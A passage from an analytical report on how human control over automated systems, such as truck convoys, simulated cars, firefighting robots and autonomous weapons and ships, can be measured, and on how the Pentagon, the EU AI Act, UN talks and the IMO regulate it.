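Time also poorly predicts how a convoy's performance changes, because one minute in unexpected roadworks may be too long, while an hour on an empty motorway may do no harm.

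### Miller's ethical version

Miller's candidate metric from the Berlin workshop, *ethical neglect tolerance*, is how far conditions can depart from what the designers expected before the risk without human oversight becomes unacceptable. It uses this departure in place of time, and *hazard states* in place of general performance. Hazard states are situations that the parties have agreed the system must avoid for ethical reasons. Analysts estimate how probable these states are with and without oversight.

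For the haulage company, one hazard state might be that the convoy blocks an ambulance. Suppose the company and the regulator accept a probability of at most 0.5 percent per hour, and analysts produce these invented estimates:

| Departure from the expected context | Without oversight | With oversight |
|---|---|---|
| None (dry motorway, light traffic) | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Slight (rain) | 0.4% | 0.1% |
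| Moderate (rain and roadworks) | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Large (snow) | 6% | 5% |

The convoy can run without oversight in rain, but it needs a driver's attention if there are also roadworks. It should not run in snow, because even an attentive driver can't bring the risk below the limit.

Real estimates would need a lot of data. To show with 95 percent confidence that a hazard state has a probability of less than 0.5 percent per hour, the company would need about 600 hours without an occurrence. It would need that many hours for each hazard state in each context. Most of the figures would have to come from simulation, because the company could not responsibly let unsupervised convoys obstruct real ambulances to collect the data. For a hazard that must not occur more than once in a million hours, the company would need about three million simulated hours, and the simulator would have to represent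 the relevant situations correctly.

Measuring how far the context departs from what was expected may be even harder. The company could count the conditions that fall outside the convoy's written operating domain, or compare the sensor data with the software's training data. But a morally important change can make little difference to the data. For example, the drone that van Diggelen and colleagues imagine might register a funeral procession as just another group of people on a road.

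Nobody appears to have built Miller's metric.

### Control or the need for control

Ordinary neglect tolerance measures how soon a system needs human control, but not whether anyone can provide it. It depends only on the machine and its surroundings, so it is the same whether the driver is an expert or asleep, and disconnecting the driver's override wouldn't change it.

The ethical version contains more information because it includes estimates with oversight. The column without oversight again shows the need for control, and the difference between the columns shows what oversight achieves. That difference should disappear if someone disconnects the override. At the roadworks, for example, the driver reduces the risk from 1.5 to 0.3 percent, which she could not do without working controls.

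Even that difference measures results rather than the driver's capacity. On a dry motorway she reduces the risk by only 0.05 percentage points, however alert she is, because the convoy seldom goes wrong there. In snow she reduces it by a full percentage point, but the convoy is still too dangerous to run.

Better software would raise the convoy's neglect tolerance and lower the driver's share of responsibility under ResQu, but neither change would mean she had become less able to step in. The company could use neglect tolerance to decide how often she must look at the display, but it would have to observe her to find out whether she looks and understands what she sees.

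## Metrics taken from operators' reports and behaviour

An inspector can assess whether a convoy driver has control by asking her or by watching what she does. Neither method is reliable on its own, because a driver may feel in control of a truck that isn't responding to her inputs, and an observer may mistake a lucky movement for an informed choice. Some researchers therefore collect both reports and behavioural data from the same people and check whether the two agree.

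### Crash analyses and interviews

Earlier studies of automated cars mostly relied on one kind of evidence each. Calvert and colleagues (2020) analysed crashes, and Suryana and colleagues (2025) interviewed Tesla drivers. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) call both approaches indirect in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*.

The crash analysis found that drivers often did not understand how well they or the system could react. Manufacturers used disclaimers to distance themselves from responsibility. This is useful evidence about the tracing condition. But an analysis that starts from crashes leaves out the trips on which drivers lacked this understanding and still arrived safely, so it can't show how often drivers have control.

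Interviews can cover uneventful trips, but they depend on memory, and the questions put to the Tesla drivers were not designed to measure meaningful human control. Researchers can shorten the delay between experience and interview by questioning people about a simulation. For *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), eight soldiers worked through a simulated mission with a robot and gave feedback on the control they experienced. Eight people can reveal problems in an early design, which was the study's purpose, but they are too few to establish how much control soldiers in general would have.

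### The Delft driving simulator

George and colleagues at Delft University of Technology had 24 students and researchers from the university, aged 23 to 36, drive a simulated car while wearing a virtual-reality headset. The car kept to 50 kilometres per hour, and the participants had no pedals, only a steering wheel that could push back. On each run of about 100 seconds, they overtook slower vehicles on a two-lane road with oncoming traffic.

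Software also steered, in one of two ways. Under *haptic shared control*, the driver and the software turned the wheel at the same time, and each could sense or counteract the other's force. Under *traded control*, the software stopped steering as soon as the driver applied more than a small force, and began to take over again once the driver had relaxed for more than a second.

Each participant drove four runs in each mode. In all eight runs, the software steered toward a motorcyclist without warning, and the car would hit him unless the driver intervened. The researchers had told participants that the system might make such mistakes.

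After each run, the participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Five came from the properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider necessary for meaningful human control, and the other two concerned safety and trust. A computer recorded the driving. The researchers had predicted how eight behavioural metrics would differ between the modes, and four predictions held:

| Metric | Prediction for shared control, compared with traded | Result |
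|---|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | Shorter | Confirmed |
| Greatest force the driver applied to the wheel | Lower | Confirmed |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist | Longer | Confirmed |
| Number of takeovers | Higher | Confirmed |
| Conflict between the driver's and the software's steering | Lower | No clear difference |
| Steering reversals per second | Lower | No clear difference |
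| Jerk (abrupt changes in the car's motion) | Lower | No clear difference |
| Deviation from the software's planned path | Higher | No clear difference |

Two of the confirmed differences may partly come from how the researchers defined the metrics. Under shared control, they counted the driver's reaction as starting when her steering began to conflict with the software's, and under traded control, when authority passed to her. They also counted takeovers differently, so a driver who keeps correcting the car for ten seconds might produce several takeovers under shared control but only one under traded control. The difference in time to collision doesn't depend on these definitions, so it is better evidence that shared control helped.

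### Ratings compared with behaviour

The comparison between ratings and behaviour went worse. George and colleagues had predicted 15 relationships. They confirmed one, found one that ran in the opposite direction, and found no clear evidence for the other 13:

| What the driver rated | Behaviour expected with a higher rating | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Having sufficient control | Faster reactions, less force, fewer reversals, less jerk, longer time to collision | *Slower* reactions went with higher ratings (slope 0.24, p = 0.01); no evidence for the rest |
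| Feeling that the vehicle understood her | Less steering conflict, fewer takeovers | Confirmed for conflict (slope −0.34, p = 0.001); no evidence for takeovers |
| Understanding the vehicle | Less conflict, fewer reversals | No evidence |
| Working together toward the same goal | Less conflict, less force, fewer reversals, fewer takeovers | No evidence |
| Feeling responsible | More takeovers, greater deviation from the planned path | No evidence |

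A slope describes how the rating changes as the behaviour increases, with the steering mode and the other metrics held constant. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the rating and the behaviour were unrelated.

If no behaviour were related to any rating, 15 independent tests at the 5 percent level would still produce at least one apparent relationship about 54 percent of the time. A common correction for this requires a p-value below about 0.003. The steering conflict result meets that threshold, but the reaction time result doesn't. The 13 tests that found no relationship are weak evidence that none exists, because 24 drivers may be too few to detect one.

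Even the confirmed relationship needs careful interpretation, because the software followed a fixed path and never adapted to anyone, so it could not have understood the participants. They felt understood when the wheel resisted them less, so a manufacturer could raise this rating by reducing the wheel's resistance, without making the car any more responsive to its driver's reasons. The rating would therefore have poor validity as a metric of the tracking condition.

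The two ratings can also diverge. In an exploratory analysis, more conflict under shared control was associated with a higher rating of sufficient control. Perhaps a driver who struggles against the steering wheel feels misunderstood but also notices that she can overpower it. If later studies confirm this, averaging the two ratings would hide the difference.

Ratings of responsibility were high in both modes. George and colleagues suggest that telling drivers beforehand that they were responsible was enough to make them accept responsibility, even if the system limited their ability to fulfil it. In Douer and Meyer's experiments, too, how responsible people felt was an unreliable guide to how much they actually contributed. A haulage company could therefore get high ratings just by reminding its drivers that they will be blamed.

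### Slower drivers who felt more in control

The reversed result for reaction time could be due to chance, but it is worth considering what it would mean if it were real.

The rating may be a poor measure of control, since a driver who trusts herself and the software too much could react late and still give herself a high score. George and colleagues doubt this explanation because shared control produced both faster reactions and higher ratings than traded control. But that comparison doesn't rule it out. Shared control could improve reaction times and ratings for everyone while, within each mode, the more complacent drivers still reacted later and felt more in control.

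Reaction time may instead be the poor measure. The software often had to swerve to overtake, so a driver needed a moment to see whether a particular swerve was a mistake. A driver who resisted every movement of the wheel would react quickly without having understood anything. The statistical model makes this explanation more plausible, because it compares reaction times while holding constant how close the near miss was. A driver who waited longer but kept the same distance from the motorcyclist may have judged the situation well.

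The driver's rating and her reaction time could also measure different things. George and colleagues point out that a late reaction requires a larger correction, which may give the driver a stronger sense of having caused the result. The rating would then reflect how much she felt she had done, and reaction time when she noticed the problem.

A further experiment could help separate these explanations. On some runs, the researchers would secretly weaken the steering, so the same turn of the wheel moved the car only half as far. On others, they would hide the motorcyclist behind a van until late in the swerve. Many runs would contain no failure, so drivers could not expect one. After each failure, the researchers would record whether the driver avoided the motorcyclist and whether she could say what the software had missed.

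| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The rating is a poor measure of control | Ratings hardly change when the steering is weak or the motorcyclist is hidden. |
| Reaction time is a poor measure of control | Ratings fall after both changes, and predict who avoids the motorcyclist and understands the failure better than reaction times do. |
| They measure different things | Ratings fall mainly when the steering is weak, and reactions slow down mainly when the motorcyclist is hidden. |
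| The original result was due to chance | Slower reactions no longer go with higher ratings. |

The experiment would need more people. With one rating and one reaction time per driver, researchers would need about 130 drivers for an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.24.

George and colleagues acknowledge that a driver who feels in control may not be. They also note that people may take more risks in a simulator, that one question can't cover a whole property, and that a short session can't show how drivers adapt over days of use. Even so, they suggest that manufacturers could one day use such experiments as evidence for type approval, and that licensing bodies could use them to test drivers. For now, the method could help a manufacturer choose between two steering designs, but only one of 15 relationships was confirmed, so an authority would have little reason to base a licence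 on it.

### The firefighting robot

The Delft researchers took the idea of combining reports with behaviour from *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024). In its scenario, a robot searches a burning building and makes routine decisions itself, but leaves a decision to its operator when it classifies the situation as morally sensitive, for example when a rescue would put firefighters at risk. The operator can also take over any other decision. The 2024 paper only proposed a method, after a discussion among five experts, and the experiment came a year later, although George and colleagues describe this work as having quantified control in a firefighting game.

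The method builds on the *cascade approach*, which Calvert, Santoni de Sio and others devised to score the tracing condition. An evaluator scores how far people exercise control, how involved the operator is, how well she understands the machine and can interact with it, and how well she understands her moral responsibility. At each step, the evaluator carries forward the lowest score so far. If a convoy driver scores 10 on her ability to interact with the trucks and 90 on everything else, her final score is 10.

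Unlike an average, this total would drop to zero if an inspector disconnected the driver's controls, as long as the interaction score reflects what the driver actually prevents.

Verhagen and colleagues proposed to measure it partly by the *hit rate*, the share of wrongly classified situations in which the operator steps in. Two of the experts considered false alarms much less important, because an operator who intervenes needlessly still keeps the responsibility. This seems to underrate false alarms. The dispatcher who stops all 100 lane changes, of which 10 are faulty, has a perfect hit rate even though she has not distinguished faulty lane changes from sound ones. Her *true discovery rate*, the share of interventions that were necessary, is only 10 percent, compared with 90 percent for Operator A, who stopped nine faulty lane changes and one sound one.

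The experts also rejected a pass mark, preferring to aim for the highest possible score. One objected that a pass mark would automate a decision that people should make. Their approach can work for a design team, but a buyer who has to accept or refuse a convoy will need either a pass mark or a person with the authority to decide.

### What 72 participants scored

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, applied the method to 72 people, who each supervised two simulated firefighting robots. One robot left them about 19 percent of the decisions, and the other left them about 71 percent. Their average control score was 46.9 percent with the robot that left them fewer decisions and 50.6 percent with the other.

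The difference was statistically significant and in the predicted direction, but it was small for such a large change in who made the decisions. The scoring method may explain this, because the total equals the participant's lowest score. That was most often the score for her understanding of the robot (39 percent of cases). Letting her make more decisions does not necessarily improve that understanding, so the total may change little.

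Taking the lowest score also wrongly assumes that the five scales are comparable. Some scores came from questionnaires, some from quiz questions about the situation and the robot, and one from recorded behaviour. If the researchers had asked harder quiz questions, the participants would have seemed to have less control. A score of 50 percent therefore doesn't mean half of full control, and a regulator couldn't compare it with a score from another experiment.

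The assessment of recorded behaviour also depended on a debatable standard. The robots rated the moral sensitivity of each situation from 0 to 6, and the more independent one kept every decision rated 5 or lower. The researchers thought that people should take back those rated 4.2 or higher, the level at which respondents in a separate survey, on average, stopped being comfortable with a machine making the decision. Participants did so in only 27 percent of cases, but this does not necessarily show poor supervision. A participant who was comfortable with the robot deciding at 4.5 had no reason to intervene, yet lost points for not intervening.

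Participants who received an explanation of each decision's possible consequences took back more decisions than the others, especially in sensitive situations, but their total control scores were not clearly higher. A company that looked only at the total would have missed this effect, which is a good reason to report the separate scores as well.

### Self-rated control in a triage simulation

The clearest warning about self-ratings comes from Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*. They had 21 people without medical training play doctors in a pandemic and assign patients to intensive care, a ward or home treatment. Each participant worked alone, then with software that gave advice, software that handled some of the patients, and software that handled all of them according to values the participant had stated beforehand.

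The researchers measured three kinds of control. *Subjective control* was the participants' own rating. *Normative control* was the share of decisions that followed the ethical guidelines, as interpreted by a medical expert. *Moral control* was the match between the decisions and the participant's stated values about, for example, age and profession.

Compliance with the guidelines differed clearly between the arrangements and was highest when people and software divided the patients. Self-rated control didn't differ significantly, even though participants couldn't influence individual decisions when the software handled every patient. This resembles the check in which an inspector disconnects the override, and the rating appears to fail it. The evidence is limited because the test used only 19 people's ratings and the participants had supplied the software's values. A non-significant difference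 also doesn't show that the ratings were equal.

A decision that showed foresight could lower a participant's compliance score. Some participants put a seriously ill but fit patient on the ward to keep an intensive-care bed free for someone who might need it more. This helped the patients as a group but broke the guideline for that patient. The moral measure was close to zero in every arrangement, including when participants worked alone. Van den Bosch and colleagues suspect that their questions did not capture the participants' values properly.

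### Situation awareness, workload and trust

Researchers also offer three older kinds of measurement as partial metrics of human control.

The *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique* (SAGAT) tests what an operator knows. The experimenter pauses a simulation and asks about the current situation, what it means and what will happen next. A convoy driver might have to say how far apart the second and third trucks are, why the gap is growing, and what the software will do at the next exit. Her score is the share of questions she answers correctly. SAGAT measures epistemic access better than a self-rating does, because the score doesn't depend on how confident she feels.

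Whether the score predicts a successful intervention is less clear. A review by Bakdash and colleagues (2022), *The validity of situation awareness for performance*, found an average correlation of only about 0.26 between measures of awareness and performance, which corresponds to roughly 7 percent of the variation. The review concerns performance in general, not interventions. Verhagen and colleagues recorded both quiz answers and interventions in the firefighting experiment, but they did not report whether people who knew more also intervened better, which would have been more direct evidence. A weak correlation is partly to be expected, because a driver may know exactly what is wrong but have no time to act or no working brake.

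Workload scales measure how demanding people found a task. The best known, the NASA Task Load Index, consists of six ratings, including mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. A very high score may indicate that the driver had no capacity left for an emergency. A low score is ambiguous, because she may have had an easy night or stopped paying attention. Ratings also don't reliably follow performance. *Dissociation of Performance and Subjective Measures of Workload* (Yeh and Wickens, 1988) described how people who try harder can do better and still report a heavier load. The triage study found a similar mismatch for *moral load*, the effort of weighing moral principles. Participants reported the least moral load when the software handled everyone, but they followed the guidelines less often than when it only advised them.

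Trust scales measure, for example, whether an operator considers a machine capable or honest. High trust does not show that the operator has control, and may reduce it. In interviews after the firefighting experiment, participants who had left decisions to the robots mostly said they did so because they trusted them. George and colleagues also cite earlier driving studies in which drivers who trusted the automation more took over later. Low trust is no better, since a driver who trusts nothing will also override the machine's good decisions. A trust score is therefore informative only if an inspector can compare it with how often the machine is right.

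Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, think that trust research has focused too much on giving people information. They propose rating the machine's *responsivity*, its ability to anticipate what is needed and respond usefully in varied situations. Their five criteria are whether the machine has the resources for its task, anticipates its human partner's needs, makes the division of work clear, understands its surroundings, and puts shared goals first. They were still turning these criteria into a scoring guide and planned to test it on people, so there was no evidence yet that the guide predicts interventions.

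The criterion about shared goals could also conflict with an operator's control. A convoy that follows the company's schedule when its driver wants to stop may score well on this criterion, although the driver can no longer stop it. Whether that is acceptable depends on whose reasons the convoy ought to follow, which a rating of the machine can't show.

### Teams that supervise several drones

All these instruments were made for one person working with one machine, or can at least be used that way. *Team Metrics* covers several operators jointly controlling several drones. It calls for measures of teamwork, coordination and readiness that are distributed across the people and machines, so that commanders can combine central and local decisions without losing oversight.

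Individual scores are not enough to assess a team of operators. Suppose two operators supervise six drones, and a SAGAT test shows that each knows what four of them are doing, a score of 67 percent. If they know about the same four drones, neither knows what the other two are doing. If their knowledge overlaps on only two drones, together they know about all six. The average score is the same in both cases, so an inspector would have to record which drones each operator knows about.

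Even with full coverage, it's possible that nobody acts, because both operators may notice that a drone has left its route and each may expect the other to deal with it. To test coordination, an inspector could stage such an event and record who takes charge, how quickly they do so, and whether the other operator knows they have. The inspector could also test readiness by staging a second event while one operator is still busy with the first. But a military unit, like a nuclear plant, may have too few teams to test for the results to be conclusive.

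## Requirements for human control adopted before measures existed

Governments have set requirements for human control before researchers have agreed on a valid metric. UN Regulation 157 is unusual because it includes both a broad standard, "sufficient time", and a ten-second minimum. More often, officials adopt a broad standard and leave the details for later, an approach Kaplow's analysis supports while cases are rare. Four examples help show whether the details then follow: a Pentagon directive, an article of the EU AI Act, the UN talks on autonomous weapons, and a new code for autonomous ships.

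### The Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The oldest of these requirements is in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which dates from November 2012. The revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has been in effect since 25 January 2023. According to the department's summary, the design of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ..."

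This duty concerns a weapon's design, so a weapon can meet it even if a commander launches it without thinking. However, the directive separately requires people who authorise, direct or operate such weapons to act with appropriate care and within the law of war.

DoD Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before the armed forces field them. According to DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing programme, the directive's 2023 revision clarified which weapons need this review. Carahsoft's *Guidance DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a vendor's summary, names the original reviewers as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the weapons must also undergo "rigorous" verification and validation and "realistic" operational testing.

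Testers can count how often a missile hits the intended target in fog and set a pass mark. The directive's phrase about human judgement gives the reviewers nothing similar to count, so they have to decide for themselves how much judgement the operator needs and whether the design allows it.

That may be reasonable. Suppose an operator has eight seconds to stop an automatic gun from firing at an incoming rocket over empty ground. Reviewers could sensibly call this appropriate but reject a drone whose operator has the same eight seconds before it attacks a vehicle in a town. An eight-second minimum would be too short for the drone, and a minimum long enough for the drone might make the gun useless.

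Critics reply that the department has never explained what the reviewers should look for. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 text. The Arms Control Association noted that the revision again did not explain "appropriate levels of human judgment." A Pentagon official described the revision as "a clarification, not a major change."

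A weapon's category also matters because it helps determine which reviews the weapon needs. The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The missiles that divide a line of tanks among themselves seem to qualify if the operator picked out those tanks. It is less clear whether they qualify if the operator selected only "armour in this valley". Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for an update because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

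The 2023 text still appears to be in force, but the Pentagon's expectations of operators are changing. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, says the doctrine describes a future shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring." According to the report, the doctrine also says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

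The Pentagon could move operators from initiating attacks to monitoring them without rewording its central requirement, because the phrase "appropriate levels" is compatible with both roles. The wording rules out very little by itself, so any real constraint has to come from the reviewers.

The department reviews its own weapons and much of the detail is secret, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the reviewers have ever refused a weapon, or sent one back for redesign, because it left too little room for human judgement. The reviews may well have shaped weapons without any metric, since a design team that expects senior officials to ask about the operator has a reason to prepare a good answer. But this is a guess about incentives, and one documented refusal would be better evidence.

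### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The European Union's requirement is more detailed. Article 14 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine. Providers, the companies that develop or sell such systems, must design them so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The full text, which Langer and colleagues reprint, specifies what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

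- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it;
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

Most of these abilities fall under what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access and causal power. The article also states a purpose, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but does not specify how many errors an overseer must catch or how quickly.

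The only number in the article is the minimum of two people who must check a remote identification. When a system identifies a person remotely, for example by face, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities. An inspector can easily check that two people signed, but it is harder to know how much the second verification adds. If each verifier wrongly confirms one false match in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm one in a hundred. If both rely on the same misleading similarity score, the figure could stay close to one in ten even if they work separately.

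Langer and colleagues expect compliance checks to fall between a checklist and an experiment. An auditor with a checklist would ask whether the overseer has been trained, whether she has been warned about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. If the haulage company used software to rank job applicants, its recruiter could meet all three requirements and still approve every ranking within four seconds.

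In an experiment, the auditor would instead plant faulty rankings and see whether the recruiter finds them. This gives much better evidence but is expensive, and Langer and colleagues point out that nobody has settled how often to repeat it. If the company has five recruiters and updates the software every month, testing each recruiter after each update would take 60 sessions a year. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear answer.

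They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always justify its choice afterwards. But a small company that wants to comply may avoid AI altogether because it can't tell what the law requires.

### The standard that was supposed to make it checkable

European lawmakers often write broad requirements for products and ask standards bodies to work out the details. Once the EU has published the reference of a *harmonised standard* in the Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the part of the law that the standard covers. The standard is voluntary, so a provider can also show compliance in other ways.

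European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, describes the delays. The European Commission requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force, and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC, the two standards bodies responsible, missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. That October, they adopted what they called exceptional measures (CEN and CENELEC, 2025), including a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

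The draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, appeared in August 2026. DIN, the German standards institute, took public comments on its edition, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), until 7 October. By October, only one harmonised standard for the Act had come out, on providers' quality management, and the others were still in development.

The headings in DIN's edition cover many of the problems that researchers describe. The draft has clauses on the time available to react, overload, cases in which it is technically impossible for people to intervene in real time, and testing for automation bias. It distinguishes continuous monitoring from intervention after an alert and from later review, and it treats disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as different functions. A clause on remote identification covers how to keep the verifiers independent, which addresses the problem of the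 shared similarity score.

A clause on reaction time could set a number of seconds or require each provider to choose and document its own. Either would help an auditor more than the word "effectively" does, but only a number set in the clause, or a fixed method for calculating one, would let the auditor compare providers.

National authorities have published advice for use until the standards are ready. AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor, wrote a guide with practical recommendations on human oversight. The guide is not binding, so a company that follows it still lacks the legal presumption of conformity that comes with following a harmonised standard.

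### What the missing standards had to do with the delay

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than two weeks before then, the European Union published an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

Its preamble gives two main reasons: standards, common specifications and alternative guidance were late, and so were the national authorities that have to enforce the rules. The legislators concluded that keeping the original date would raise the cost of implementation too much. When the Commission proposed the change in November 2025, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen similarly explained that she wanted standards, specifications and guidelines to be in place before the duties applied, according to TRT World's *EU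 delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*.

The official reasons may not fully explain the delay. TRT World also mentions reports that large American and European technology companies had lobbied for looser rules. *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) cites campaign groups' finding that 69 percent of Commission meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16 percent with non-governmental organisations. These figures show who had access to the Commission, but not whether that access changed its decisions. The standards bodies had missed both deadlines before the Commission made its proposal, so the stated problem was real. Missing standards were a principal reason for the delay but not the only one, and the evidence does not show how much they mattered compared with the lobbying.

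A defender of the maxim can cite this as a requirement that could not take effect without a way to check it, although the missing pieces were standards and officials rather than specifically a metric. A harmonised standard can consist of inspections and pass-or-fail tests. Providers were also free to show compliance without the standards, but the legislators judged that this would be too costly and that different countries might interpret the rules differently. Their judgement supports the claim that requirements are of limited use without an agreed check, but not the claim that they are meaningless without one.

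The Commission had proposed that the duties start only after the standards were available, with December 2027 as the latest date for uses such as hiring, as Leaseurope, an industry association, explains. The legislators rejected this and set fixed dates in the final law, so Article 14 will apply even if the standard for human oversight is late again.

Postponement has a lasting effect because the Act mostly exempts older systems. A provider that lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk model before the new date can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, told Soares that hiring software sold before December 2027 might stay outside the Act indefinitely. In 2029, the haulage company could therefore buy an older ranking program whose provider never had to make effective oversight possible.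 Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030.

The same amendment weakened Article 4, which originally required companies to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff who work with AI. Companies must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but they need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual." The legislators cited the burden on small companies and the differences between companies, not the lack of a test. Still, the change shows that a law can deal with a human quality that is hard to check by requiring an effort instead of a result. An inspector can verify that a course took place, but compliance no longer depends on whether anyone learned enough from it.

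### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

International negotiators have discussed a requirement for human control over weapons for more than a decade but have not yet adopted one. The discussions take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where a group of governmental experts drafts possible rules. Working drafts from 2024 and 2025 used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines "judgement", which the United States prefers, with "control", which other states prefer, and "context-appropriate" does not specify how much of either a commander needs.

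Before the convention's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, the experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that states gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. The conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November without an agreement to negotiate a treaty, although the UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding one by the end of 2026.

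Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the decision a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and pointed out that a month earlier, in a UN General Assembly committee, 163 states had supported negotiations on an instrument.

Better metrics would probably not have changed the outcome. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters, says that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A government that does not want a binding limit on its weapons has little reason to accept one just because compliance can be measured reliably. Metrics might matter more later, if governments that are willing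 to accept limits worry that their rivals will cheat.

The proposals also differ in how much they depend on a measure of control. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that directly target people. An inspector with access to a weapon's software and target profiles could check much of its compliance without assessing the operator. The ICRC also wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, which would require some agreement on how much unpredictability is too much. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, would ban systems that people cannot meaningfully control. To enforce that ban, states would need to settle most of the open questions about human control.

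The draft is not binding, so no state has had to change or abandon a weapon because of it. Existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and obliges the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take feasible precautions, but no dedicated protocol specifies how much control a person must keep.

### The code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, included a provisional stage in its plan for regulating autonomous ships. In May 2026 its Maritime Safety Committee adopted the MASS Code, the first international code for autonomous and remotely controlled cargo ships. The code took effect on 1 July but is not mandatory, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026).

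The code is *goal-based*, meaning that it starts with an aim and the functions a ship must perform to achieve it, and allows different technical solutions. The overall aim is that autonomous ships should be as safe, secure and clean as people expect a conventional ship to be. Baird Maritime's *IMO finalises new safety code for autonomous ships* lists chapters of the draft on risk assessment, alert management, watchkeeping, connectivity and remote operations. Other chapters cover the approval process, surveys and certificates, so a state that applies the code has a procedure for checking ships even where there is no fixed metric.

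The conventional ship serves as a reference, as an older cockpit does when aircraft manufacturers justify the size of a flight crew. It is a sensible reference for collisions, fires and oil spills, but less helpful for human control, because an uncrewed ship could match a conventional ship's accident record even if the people responsible for it on shore had very little influence.

MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* reports that under the code, the master keeps overall responsibility at all times, even when not on board. The master's legal role and the duties of remote operators had been among the unresolved questions in an earlier IMO review, according to Schuler (2026) in *IMO Adopts First-Ever Global Rules for Autonomous Ships*.

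An inspector can easily find out who a ship's master is, but also needs to know whether the master has enough control over the ship to justify being responsible for it. If the master is in an office ashore and the satellite link fails for two minutes, a ship moving at 15 knots travels about 930 metres before the link returns. Unless the ship can stay safe during the outage, the master is responsible for something she cannot influence. Assessors could therefore compare the longest likely outage with the time the ship can operate safely without her, much as nuclear engineers compare the time a crew needs to act with the time available.

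In the next stage, an *experience-building phase*, regulators and companies will collect operating data. The committee expects to set up a working group for this phase in December 2026. Work on a mandatory code should start in 2028, and the code should be adopted by July 2030 and enter into force on 1 January 2032. If the IMO keeps to this timetable, ships will have operated under the voluntary code for five and a half years before any state has to apply a binding one.

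This resembles the process Chang describes for thermometers, in which people use an imperfect standard to develop a better one. It also avoids punishing companies based on an untested measure. But the data may be unrepresentative, because few crewless or remotely operated ships are in service, and the companies that volunteer first may be the most careful or may choose short, easy routes. Five years of calm crossings with experienced masters would reveal little about a tired master supervising several ships in a storm.

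### What followed from each requirement

The four cases are at very different stages:

| Requirement | Who checks it | Refusals or changes to designs | Work on measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, since 2012 | Senior officials and weapons testers | Hard for outsiders to establish | The 2023 revision still left "appropriate" undefined |
| Article 14 of the AI Act, since 2024 | Providers, assessment bodies and national authorities, once the duties apply | No enforcement before December 2027 | Draft standard published in August 2026 |
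| UN text on autonomous weapons, not yet adopted | Nobody | None required | Left to the experts' further work |
| IMO code, since July 2026 | States that choose to apply it | Too early to judge | Collection of operating data planned |

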